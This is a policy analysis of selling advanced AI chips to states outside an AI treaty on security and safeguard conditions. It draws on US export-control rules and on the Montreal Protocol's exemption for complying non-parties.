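# Selling advanced AI chips to states outside an AI agreement if they accept security and safeguard terms

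## AI chips, export controls and the position of outside states

Advanced AI chips are data-center processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale abroad through export controls, which make certain sales illegal without a government license. An international agreement to limit AI development could include similar controls. The states it binds, called Parties, would sell chips to one another but not to states that have not joined, called non-parties or outside states.

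No AI treaty bans chip trade with non-members, so no state has bought chips under an exception to one. The existing system is the national law of a single supplier, the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses chip exports. This system's record is evidence about selling chips on conditions but not about treaties, and the difference matters a good deal to an outside state.

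### Why chips are a point of control

Governments can control the supply of advanced AI chips more easily than the spread of research papers and model files, which cross borders in seconds and which they can do little to stop. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design nearly all the advanced AI chips in use outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government with authority over any of these steps can affect almost the whole supply. The main gap in this control is China's own chip industry, which matters more the longer buyers have reason to look for another seller.

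Officials can also count chips. As of August 2026, the US export regulations, as reproduced on the site CustomsMobile, required license applicants to file a purchase order and state the chips' combined computing power. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order.

Quantity matters because developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, on very large clusters of chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it announced four months later it would not enforce. BIS described the aim as regulating the spread of the most advanced models and of large chip clusters. The rule would have let each customer buy a fixed amount of computing power every year without a license, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). BIS was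 evidently willing to leave purchases of that size unlicensed and concentrate on bulk buyers. This reasoning is weaker for an agreement also meant to limit the use of finished models, since running a model can take far fewer chips than training it.

### Measuring a chip's power

US rules express a chip's power as one number, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

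TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers' datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

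Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its H100 chip, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculation, which doesn't use the shortcut, so the speed it counts is half the advertised one, or 1,979 trillion. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

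The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) keeps that figure. Data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fall under control if they pack enough performance into each square millimeter, which stops a buyer from assembling the same power out of smaller chips. Current products are far above the line, as the values in the National Law Review show:

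| Hardware | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 11.3 |

Total processing performance (TPP) can be added across chips, so a regulator can use the same unit to set a limit for a whole data center. A rack of 72 B200s, for example, has a TPP of 2,592,000. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its memory is larger and faster, and memory speed greatly affects how well a chip runs large models.

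### How a US export license works

An exporter first classifies the product, then looks up the destination. Chips above the thresholds fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and computers that contain them fall under entry 4A090. US regulations sort states into country groups by trust or risk. Group A:5 holds close partners. Group D:5 holds the 22 states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold states that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns. Because a state can be in more than one group, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2023 required licenses for states in D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6, a further group of partners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gave the United Arab Emirates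 its own terms.

An exporter has to trace a buyer's ownership as well as its location, because a Chinese company can open a subsidiary in a state where sales need no license. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS guidance of May 2026 requires a license for a sale to a company anywhere outside the United States if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 state.

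Exporters can still sell chips that require a license if they obtain one. BIS and other agencies review each application under a stated policy, which largely determines the outcome. Under the 2023 rule, most applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau had a presumption of approval, while those for D:5 had a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review falls between these two policies, and it is where the applicant's evidence matters most.

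In January 2026 BIS moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit sits just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's B200. To qualify, the exporter has to certify that:

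- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export;
- the buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips over a network.

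The exporter must also list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Without the certification, the presumption of denial returns. These conditions protect American supply and keep unapproved users out. They do not cap the models that an approved buyer may train, beyond the end-use bans already in force. Members of an AI agreement would probably want such a cap more than any other condition.

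Factories in Asia make most of the chips, so controls that applied only to goods leaving American ports would achieve little. BIS controls foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, can still fall under US control if it derives from an American design, American design software or equipment designed in the United States. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need a US license. The requirement also covers later re-exports between foreign countries and transfers between users within a country. The November 2026 rule kept the provision's worldwide reach for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

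### Diversion and remote access

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that the seller's government did not approve. It is why states that are not under embargo still need licenses. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS extended controls to more destinations, including Vietnam, Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to obtain restricted items. The extended controls applied to all buyers in those states, whether or not they had diverted anything.

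Remote access lets a user run computations on a chip without possessing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a company rents capacity in someone else's data center. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. BIS restricted the practice in its November 2026 rule. Remote access complicates the terms for outside states, because an inspector can find every chip in its proper rack while a user whom the seller would have refused trains a model on those chips from abroad.

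### How a treaty ban would differ

An AI agreement's ban on chip sales to non-members might look much like current US practice at the border. Each Party would have to carry out the ban through its own licensing law, and in the United States BIS would presumably do this. But the ban would apply to buyers based on whether they had joined the agreement, whereas US controls depend on their relations with the United States. A close US partner in group A:5 can buy most chips without a license today, but could buy none under the ban if it declined to join. If China joined, it would gain access that US law now restricts.

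An AI agreement would also change the seller's position. BIS justified its January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and export law does not require the United States to limit its own AI development. A Party to an AI agreement would be asking outside states to accept limits it had accepted itself. That request is easier to defend, though a state that took no part in writing the limits may still object to them.

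National controls also change quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, without prior notice or public comment, under an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The AI Diffusion Rule was formally rescinded 22 months after publication, and BIS declined to enforce it for most of that time. A government planning a data center over ten years cannot rely much on such terms. Treaty terms are harder to amend, which would help an outside state that complies, but would also slow members down in closing any loopholes they found.

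Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The members of an AI agreement therefore could not legally require a non-party to admit inspectors or cap its training runs, but they could refuse to sell it chips until it agreed to do so.

### Between a ban and open sales

If the members of an AI agreement sold chips to everyone, outside states could free-ride on the members' restraint. They would be safer if that restraint made a dangerous AI system less likely, yet they would have given up nothing for it. With unlimited chips, they could also host the development that the members had renounced and gain the companies and investment that come with it. Members who saw this happening would have less reason to hold back themselves.

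A ban on sales to all non-parties removes that opportunity, but it also penalizes states that are doing no harm. A government may stay outside because its parliament has not ratified the agreement, or because it objects to one clause while respecting the rest. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, cannot join most treaties because of its disputed status. A blanket ban treats all of these like a state that is racing to build what the agreement forbids. Since good conduct would not get them any chips, they have no reason to behave well and a strong reason to find another supplier. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) heard a similar complaint about its first chip controls, when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods if the rules were too broad. BIS replied that it shared the concern about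 controls that one country imposes alone. This risk would be smaller under an agreement that included every major chip-making state.

Conditional access is a middle course in which members sell to an outside state if it accepts their terms. The ozone treaty similarly let members trade with a state that had not joined but was found to meet the treaty's obligations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) summarizes the US AI Diffusion Rule as promising chips and models to destinations willing to take certain safety and security measures. When BIS reviews sales to the five countries it added in November 2026, it considers how well each state's export controls work, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes, so a government's conduct can count in its buyers' favor.

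Members of an AI agreement that want to sell chips to outside states must first set the terms. Security terms are meant to prevent the diversion or theft of chips and the models stored with them. Safeguard terms limit what users may do with the chips and require inspections or reports to show that users comply. A certifier must then decide whether a state or buyer meets the terms. This could be the supplier's government, the members acting together or an independent body. The certifier may approve one shipment at a time or approve the buyer in advance, as the United States has done with validated end users, to whom exporters can ship without a license for each sale. After delivery, someone must check that the chips are still in place and that only permitted users are running permitted work on them. The members also need a way to withdraw access, which is difficult once the chips are in another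 state's data centers. Finally, they must consider how the offer affects membership, because a state that can buy chips without joining has one less reason to join.

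## How the ozone treaty let complying non-parties trade

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), halons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Refrigerators and aerosol cans used CFCs, and fire extinguishers used halons. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, but many had not in the first years. The treaty's Parties banned trade in the chemicals with states that had not joined, except those that kept to the treaty's limits anyway.

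This exception is the closest precedent for conditionally selling AI chips to outside states, but it has a limited record of use. The Parties applied it to about two dozen states and territories, usually for about a year at a time. Most already belonged to the treaty and had only been slow to accept an amendment.

### Article 4 and its eighth paragraph

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) bans trade with non-parties in one group of chemicals at a time. The consolidated text, which includes changes up to 2018, requires each Party to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties as of January 1990, and exports to them as of January 1993. Later paragraphs extend these bans to groups of chemicals added later. Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making these chemicals, and may not offer new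 subsidies, credit or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help non-parties produce them.

An accounting rule in Article 3 gives sellers a further reason to stay away from non-parties. The treaty caps each Party's consumption, which it defines as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Since 1993, Parties have not been able to subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption. A Party that made 100 tonnes of a CFC and sold 30 tonnes to a non-party counted as having consumed all 100. The sale used up 30 tonnes of the Party's consumption allowance, which was shrinking every few years.

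The exception in paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with an outside state if a Meeting of the Parties, the regular conference of all members, finds that state "in full compliance with Article 2, Articles 2A to 2J and this Article". The state must also have submitted data showing its compliance.

Articles 2 to 2J are the control measures, which set the caps and phase-out dates. An outside state had to meet the same caps as a Party. Article 5 gives developing countries that have joined ten extra years to meet the main caps. Paragraph 8 does not mention Article 5, so on a literal reading a developing country outside the treaty got no extra time and may have faced stricter terms than one that had joined.

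"This Article" means Article 4 itself, so the outside state had to ban trade with other non-parties just as members did. Otherwise it could have bought CFCs from members and passed them on to a state that members refused to supply. A similar clause for AI chips would require the buyer's government to run its own export controls.

The data are the yearly production, imports and exports of each chemical, which Article 7 also requires Parties to report. A state without actual figures may send its best estimates.

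Paragraph 8 gives a complying state less than full membership would. It lets Parties trade with that state but does not oblige them to. It lifts only the bans on trade in chemicals and products, so the duties concerning technology and subsidies remain. The accounting rule also seems to still apply, at least on paper, because it is in Article 3 and paragraph 8 overrides only Article 4. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell chips to a complying outside state while withholding the lithography machines needed to make chips.

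In the 1987 treaty, paragraph 8 covered only imports, so a complying outside state could sell CFCs and products containing them to members. It did not need to cover exports because the treaty barred only developing-country Parties from exporting to non-parties. The London Amendment of 1990 extended the export ban to every Party and widened paragraph 8 to exempt exports to complying outside states. The duties an outside state had to meet also grew with each amendment. In 1992 it had to comply with Articles 2A to 2E, and today it would have to comply with Articles 2A to 2J.

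Under paragraph 9, a state can be a party to the treaty for one chemical and a non-party for another, because "State not party" includes any state that has not agreed to the controls on the chemical in question. In early 1993, for example, Belgium belonged to the original Protocol but had not ratified the London Amendment, which added more chemicals, so it was a non-party for trade in those chemicals.

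### Colombia and the 1993 applications

The Parties first used paragraph 8 at their Fourth Meeting, in Copenhagen in November 1992, a few weeks before the export ban took effect. Colombia had not yet joined, but it had sent data to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the secretariat, and again to the meeting. In UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, the Parties found Colombia in full compliance and granted it an exemption that ran from 1 January 1993 until the treaty entered into force for it. Colombia did not have to file new data or seek renewal, which made its exemption more generous than any later one in the 1990s.

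The same meeting created a general procedure for all other non-parties, set out in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* (1992). A non-party had until 31 March 1993, about four months, to notify the secretariat that it was in full compliance and to send supporting data. If it did both, the Parties would treat it as compliant until their Fifth Meeting. The secretariat would pass the data to the Implementation Committee, ten member governments that review compliance, and the Fifth Meeting would make the final decision after hearing the Committee's comments.

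Paragraph 8 requires a Meeting of the Parties to determine that a state complies. This meeting determined in advance that any state which filed the right papers on time would provisionally count as complying. The export ban began in January, and the decision meant that those states did not have to wait for a finding at the next meeting in November. A state could therefore keep receiving supplies on the basis of its own declaration for more than seven months before the Parties ruled on its figures.

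The provisional exemption gave outside states only part of what paragraph 8 allowed. It suspended the bans on exports to them but not on imports from them, so they could buy controlled chemicals from members but got no new right to sell them any. Members of an AI agreement would probably want the same arrangement for most outside states, which buy chips but don't make them.

The Implementation Committee reviewed the filings in Geneva on 26 August 1993, in a one-day meeting that also dealt with several other subjects. Seven of its ten members attended. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993) records the results for 22 applicants:

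| Applicant's position | Data satisfied the decision | Committee wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Protocol altogether | Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Viet Nam | Comoros, Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname |
| Outside the London Amendment only | Belgium, Hong Kong, Jordan, Nicaragua, Poland, Sudan, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | Malta |

Nine of the ten applicants that had joined the treaty but not the amendment satisfied the Committee, compared with four of the twelve that had never joined the treaty. The Committee faulted the unsuccessful filings for missing information and did not accuse any of these states of exceeding a cap. States already in the treaty had experience with its reporting system, while several of the others were poor countries that may have had little idea how much CFC they imported. A test that relies on reported data can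 exclude a state that is doing no harm if its government cannot produce the data.

The Committee mainly checked whether the reported data were complete. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied the Committee's first years and found that it had never tried to verify the data, although it had the power to do so. The secretariat checked whether incoming figures looked reasonable and raised any doubts with the government concerned, but its reports to the Committee covered missing data, not suspected errors. The finding of "full compliance" therefore rested on each government's own reporting.

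The treaty was more lenient with members. At the same August meeting, the Committee noted that only 55 of the 100 Parties due to report had fulfilled their reporting duties. Twelve that had ratified before the end of 1991 had never sent any data, and the Committee responded by arranging a meeting with them. Because they were Parties, Article 4 did not block trade with them, while an outside state with gaps in its data risked losing its supply. This difference has some logic, because members have accepted a legal duty that their partners can hold them to. But an outside state asked to prove that it complies with an AI agreement would certainly notice if members did not have to do the same.

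### Who kept the exemption

The Fifth Meeting, in Bangkok in November 1993, was supposed to settle the position of the states that had filed data. It could have confirmed the exemption for every state whose data had satisfied the Committee, but UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended it only for Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey. The decision also told the secretariat to inform the non-parties that had filed data that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties.

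All four had shown compliance for 1992, as Malta had apparently supplied what was missing from its file in August. Other states had shown compliance too, but these four had asked for an extension while they completed ratification of the London Amendment. UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records one such request, from a delegate who said that his country already complied but had not finished ratifying. Myanmar and Viet Nam, whose data the Committee had accepted, also sent delegates to Bangkok as non-parties, but neither got an extension.

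Paragraph 8 offers trade to any outside state that behaves like a member, including one that never intends to join. In practice, the Parties seem to have also required that a state be on its way to joining. Every individual exemption whose terms are described here went to a state that was expected to ratify, and the Parties used the clause mostly to cover governments with slow ratification procedures until they joined. Colombia, Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar and Viet Nam had all joined the Protocol by early 1995, so nobody learned how the exception would work for a state determined to stay outside.

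The extension for the four states lasted until the Sixth Meeting, on the condition that they sent data for 1993 by 31 March 1994. The Parties added that they would grant any later exemption of this kind only in accordance with paragraph 8, which suggests they were somewhat uncomfortable with the shortcut they had taken in Copenhagen.

In UNEP's *Decision VI/4*, the Sixth Meeting in 1994 accepted the new figures from Poland and Turkey. It asked both for another set by 31 March 1995 to establish that they were still eligible for "treatment as Parties" in 1995–1996, and it welcomed their plans to ratify in 1995. Turkey ratified that year and Poland in 1996. The decision no longer mentions Malta and Jordan, presumably because they had ratified before the meeting.

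These findings covered the easiest years of the phase-out. In 1992 and 1993, the caps on the main CFCs and halons only held consumption at its 1986 level. In January 1994 the CFC cap fell to a quarter of that level and the halon cap to zero, and in 1996 the CFC cap also fell to zero. According to Victor, the Implementation Committee considered the expected non-compliance of five states in 1995, including Poland. He lists only Belarus, Russia and Ukraine as out of compliance when he wrote, so Poland may have met its caps. Still, Poland's compliance was in doubt a year after the Parties had certified it in 1994, so the requirement to file new data every year looks sensible.

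Short exemptions also meant that the Parties didn't have to vote to end a state's access. Each exemption lapsed unless a later meeting renewed it, so the state that wanted access had to gather support. This suited chemicals that users had to keep buying. It would be less effective for chips, which keep working in a data center after the seller's permission lapses.

### Later amendments

The Parties returned to paragraph 8 a decade later because of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as less damaging substitutes for CFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 controlled HCFC consumption. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 added controls on production and required its Parties to ban HCFC trade with non-parties from January 2004.

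A paper that UNEP circulated for the Fifteenth Meeting, in 2003, explains that the difficulty arose because the treaty had never before split the controls on one substance between two amendments. If a state had accepted the limits on HCFC consumption but not those on production, paragraph 9 did not make clear whether it counted as a party, and its trade in HCFCs depended on that status.

The Fifteenth Meeting let states that had not ratified keep trading temporarily if they sent certain information to the secretariat by 31 March 2004. This arrangement expired at the end of the Seventeenth Meeting, in December 2005. Belgium, Poland and Portugal had told the secretariat that they were ratifying, but they had not finished by then. Under UNEP's *Decision XVII/3*, the Seventeenth Meeting found the three in full compliance, based on their Article 7 data and a review by the Implementation Committee.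 It exempted them from the trade restrictions between 17 December 2005 and the end of the Eighteenth Meeting, in 2006. UNEP's *Decision XVII/4* gave Tajikistan the same terms.

This procedure followed the text of paragraph 8 more closely than the 1993 procedure did. The Committee reviewed the data first, the Meeting made its own finding about named states, and the exemption had a fixed end. Belgium and Poland had also needed help over the London Amendment, so even willing governments were repeatedly late.

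The rules could also change for states that had done nothing new. The Parties later sped up the HCFC phase-out and moved the first limits for developing countries from 2016 to 2013. UNEP records that they then annulled part of the 2003 definition of a non-party to match the new date. This probably explains the last of the nine decisions listed in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*. In 2012, just before the new limits began, the Twenty-Fourth Meeting applied paragraph 8 to Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua, none of which had accepted the Beijing Amendment.

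An AI agreement would run into this problem sooner, because its members would have to revise their limits as chips and training methods improved, and some would be slow to ratify each revision. If the agreement treated late ratifiers as outside states for the newest chips, it would need a procedure like paragraph 8 for its own members, even if no state outside the agreement ever applied.

### Taiwan and Hong Kong

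The exception in paragraph 8 refers to a "State not party". It should have mattered more to Taiwan than to almost anyone else, because Taiwan's disputed status as a state kept it out of the Protocol, but the same dispute makes the wording a problem for Taiwan.

The Parties do not seem to have used the exception for Taiwan. Taiwan is not among the 22 applicants that the Implementation Committee reviewed in August 1993, and none of the nine decisions on UNEP's list names it in the title. Taiwanese participants did attend the Bangkok meeting. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-funded Taiwanese laboratory, was listed under "other organizations". A speaker for a non-governmental organization told the delegates about its work, which included hosting an ozone conference in Taipei. Members may still have traded with Taiwan without a formal finding, because each Party enforced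 Article 4 through its own law and could have chosen to treat Taiwan as compliant.

Hong Kong was not a state either, but the Committee accepted its data because it was then a British territory and Britain was a Party. Britain could ratify amendments on behalf of its territories, and the British officials Nolan and Godfrey expected trade difficulties only if it did not ratify the London Amendment for them before 10 August 1993. Taiwan had no Party acting for it in this way. China claims to represent Taiwan internationally, but the authorities in Taipei, who hold the data and control the ports, do not accept that claim.

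This gap was a minor problem for CFCs because members could buy the chemicals from one another, but it could wreck an agreement on AI chips. If members copied Article 4 and banned imports from non-parties, they would cut themselves off from Taiwan's factories, their main source of chips. They would need paragraph 8 in its 1987 form, so that a complying non-party could sell to members, and a broader term than "State", so that the paragraph covered Taiwan. The World Trade Organization solved the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI agreement could use that phrase in its non-party clause even if China objected to Taiwan's full membership.

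### How far the comparison holds for chips

The ozone exception shows that a treaty can ban trade with non-parties but exempt those that follow its rules. The Parties' finding that an outside state complied applied to every member, so that state did not have to satisfy each seller separately. The duty to comply with Article 4, which restricts trade with non-parties, would also suit a chip agreement, because chips, like CFCs, are easy to resell. Other bodies could make the finding, but the ozone Parties kept that decision for themselves.

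A complying outside state had to keep the rules without any vote on them. Eight non-parties attended the Bangkok meeting and two spoke, but only Parties could take decisions. A two-thirds vote of the Parties, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, can also tighten the caps on chemicals already controlled, and the new caps bind every Party without fresh ratification. An outside state that wanted to stay "in full compliance" would have to follow each of these cuts. It also missed the benefits of membership, such as the treaty's fund for developing countries, for which the Bangkok meeting approved a budget of $510 million for 1994–1996. States accepted this for a year or so while their parliaments finished ratifying. A government that planned to stay outside an AI agreement for good might be less willing to follow limits that others could change at any time.

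The comparison is weakest on verification. To measure ozone compliance, a government adds up what its factories made and what crossed its borders, and compares the national total with a cap. Others can check part of this, since Parties must report their exports to non-parties and these should match the imports the buyer reports. The method was far from perfect even for CFCs. Victor reports that US customs officers found importers using false documents to pass off new chemicals as recycled ones, and that the phase-out had made some of the chemicals as valuable as illegal drugs.

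Members of an AI agreement could use the same method to learn how many chips a state had bought, but not where the chips were a year later, who was renting them or what model those users were training. A state's national total could be accurate even while one data center in the country was breaking the agreement. The reports would also come too late. Parties to the Protocol have nine months after the end of a year to report on it, and even the exempted states had three months. A developer could start and finish a large training run before the first figures were due.

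Past conduct is also weaker evidence of future compliance for AI chips than it was for CFCs. Almost every country used CFCs in 1992, so a state that had held its consumption down had done something that cost it money and that it would probably keep doing. Very few countries train frontier AI models. Most outside states could truthfully report that they had never exceeded a limit on training, because they had never owned enough chips to do so. A test based on last year's data would approve nearly all of them, and the chips they then bought would give them the means to break the rule. The terms of sale therefore have to govern what happens after delivery, at particular sites and for particular users.

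## Choosing the terms an outside state must accept

A chip sale can carry security terms, which protect against diversion and theft, and safeguard terms, which govern how the buyer uses the chips. US export rules contain many security terms and few safeguard terms because American officials have mainly worried about who gets the chips. Members of an AI agreement would also have to worry that a buyer could keep the chips secure but use them to train a model the agreement forbids.

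### Security terms

A ban on resale prevents the simplest form of diversion, in which a buyer passes the chips to someone the seller would have refused. The ban costs the buyer money, because a buyer who can't sell old chips has to write off their full price. To show compliance, the buyer can keep a register of serial numbers for inspectors to check against the chips in the racks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with such a register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under their draft, members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction,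 so nobody could report good chips as scrap and sell them.

Physical and network security protects both the hardware and the files on it. Locks and guards will stop a burglar, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows down the data center's engineers. A contract that requires "adequate" security leaves each seller to decide what that means. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments agree on a common standard, and points to a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Auditors could then test a data center against a specific level, though the buyer would have to show them its defenses.

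Customer screening matters when the chip buyer rents out computing power. The buyer checks who each customer is and who owns it, which makes it harder for a banned company to rent chips through a front. The buyer has to pay for screening staff and loses some customers who won't name their owners. It can show its records to auditors, but they will probably miss any false identity that the buyer missed.

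Limits on remote access go further than screening because they can exclude whole groups of users, such as everyone in certain countries. They cost the most for states that built data centers to serve foreign customers. Access logs show which accounts used the chips, but not whether an approved customer was running jobs for someone else.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule covered chips and also regulated, in every country, where companies could store the weights of advanced models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A duty to protect weights prevents dangerous models from leaking from a buyer's data center. If the duty covers the buyer's own models, it also prevents the buyer from publishing them for anyone to download. Compliance is hard to prove because a thief who copies a file leaves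 the original in place.

Matching export controls stop the buyer's country from becoming a transit point. Only a government can accept this term. It needs a law, a licensing office and customs officers who can recognize an AI server, and it has to refuse sales to neighbors it may want to please. It can easily publish the law, but to prove that officials enforce it, it needs a record of refused licenses, seizures and prosecutions, which it won't have if the law is new.

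### Safeguard terms

A quantity cap keeps a buyer from owning enough chips for a very large training run, whatever it intends to do with them. It is the easiest term to check because sellers' shipping records show how many chips they have delivered, although these records omit smuggled and domestically made chips. The cap also restricts access for hospitals, banks and others with harmless uses for the chips, and governments resent it. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports that critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called its country limits unrealistic and unenforceable. The states affected included Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, which are US allies in NATO.

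Suppliers may also want caps for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended partnerships on Gulf data centers with "security measures and safeguards" to ensure that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake the United States in computing power. A cap set for that purpose could be far too high for an AI agreement, or needlessly low for a buyer who only wants to run existing models.

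A limit on training is the term closest to the purpose of an AI agreement. Drafters usually express it as a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The newer draft by Scher and colleagues counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs in training. It has three limits:

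- Above 10^24 FLOP, members may not train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval before they start.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, they may not train an existing model further.

An outside state that accepted only a limit on new models could download a powerful existing one and keep improving it, so the terms of sale would need the third limit as well.

The buyer gives up the most to get training approved. A developer has to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. An outside state would therefore expose its companies' trade secrets to the two leading AI powers. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns out of its assessment of checking methods, so a method that works well technically may still be one that no outside state would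 accept.

Compliance is also hard to prove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that manufacturers build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would let governments check compliance in any country and give manufacturers a larger market. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough for governments to depend on, including meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. For now, a seller that wanted to limit training would have to send people to check that the buyer was complying.

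Incident reports can help with security, as when a server is stolen, or help enforce the safeguards, as when someone starts a forbidden training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a member that discovers such a run to report it and stop it. A buyer may lose access to future chips if it reports an incident honestly, so it has a reason to keep quiet, and a seller that receives no reports can't tell whether any incidents occurred. Members could reduce this problem by promising to treat a promptly reported incident more leniently than one they discover themselves.

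Any fixed number in these terms will also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A quantity cap or training limit that was safe when the parties signed would therefore be about nine times too generous after two years. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the United States and China approve an extension. A sales contract with an outside state would need a similar clause, so the buyer would be agreeing in advance to limits it hadn't seen.

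### How a secure data center could break the agreement

An outside state could keep its chips secure and still use them for training that the draft agreement forbids. Suppose it buys 10,000 H200 chips for a national data center and resells none of them. Soldiers guard the building, and all the users are citizens screened by the government. Nobody can log in from abroad, and the weights never leave the site. The state also has a strict export law. It could still train its own model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is over the draft's limit.

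The time this takes follows from a calculation by Scher and colleagues. They assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. That is 16 chips × 731 days, or about 11,700 chip-days, so:

days to reach 10^24 FLOP = 11,700 ÷ number of chips

The formula also holds for the H200, which has the same TPP.

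| H100 or H200 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (forbidden above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,700 | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The state in the example could use its 10,000-chip data center to exceed the agreement's computing limit in little more than a day. With only the AI Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance of about 1,700 chips a year, it would need a week. Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit, slightly below the computing used for leading models in August 2025, and negotiators might settle on a higher one. But with the larger data center, a limit a hundred times higher would delay the state by only about four months.

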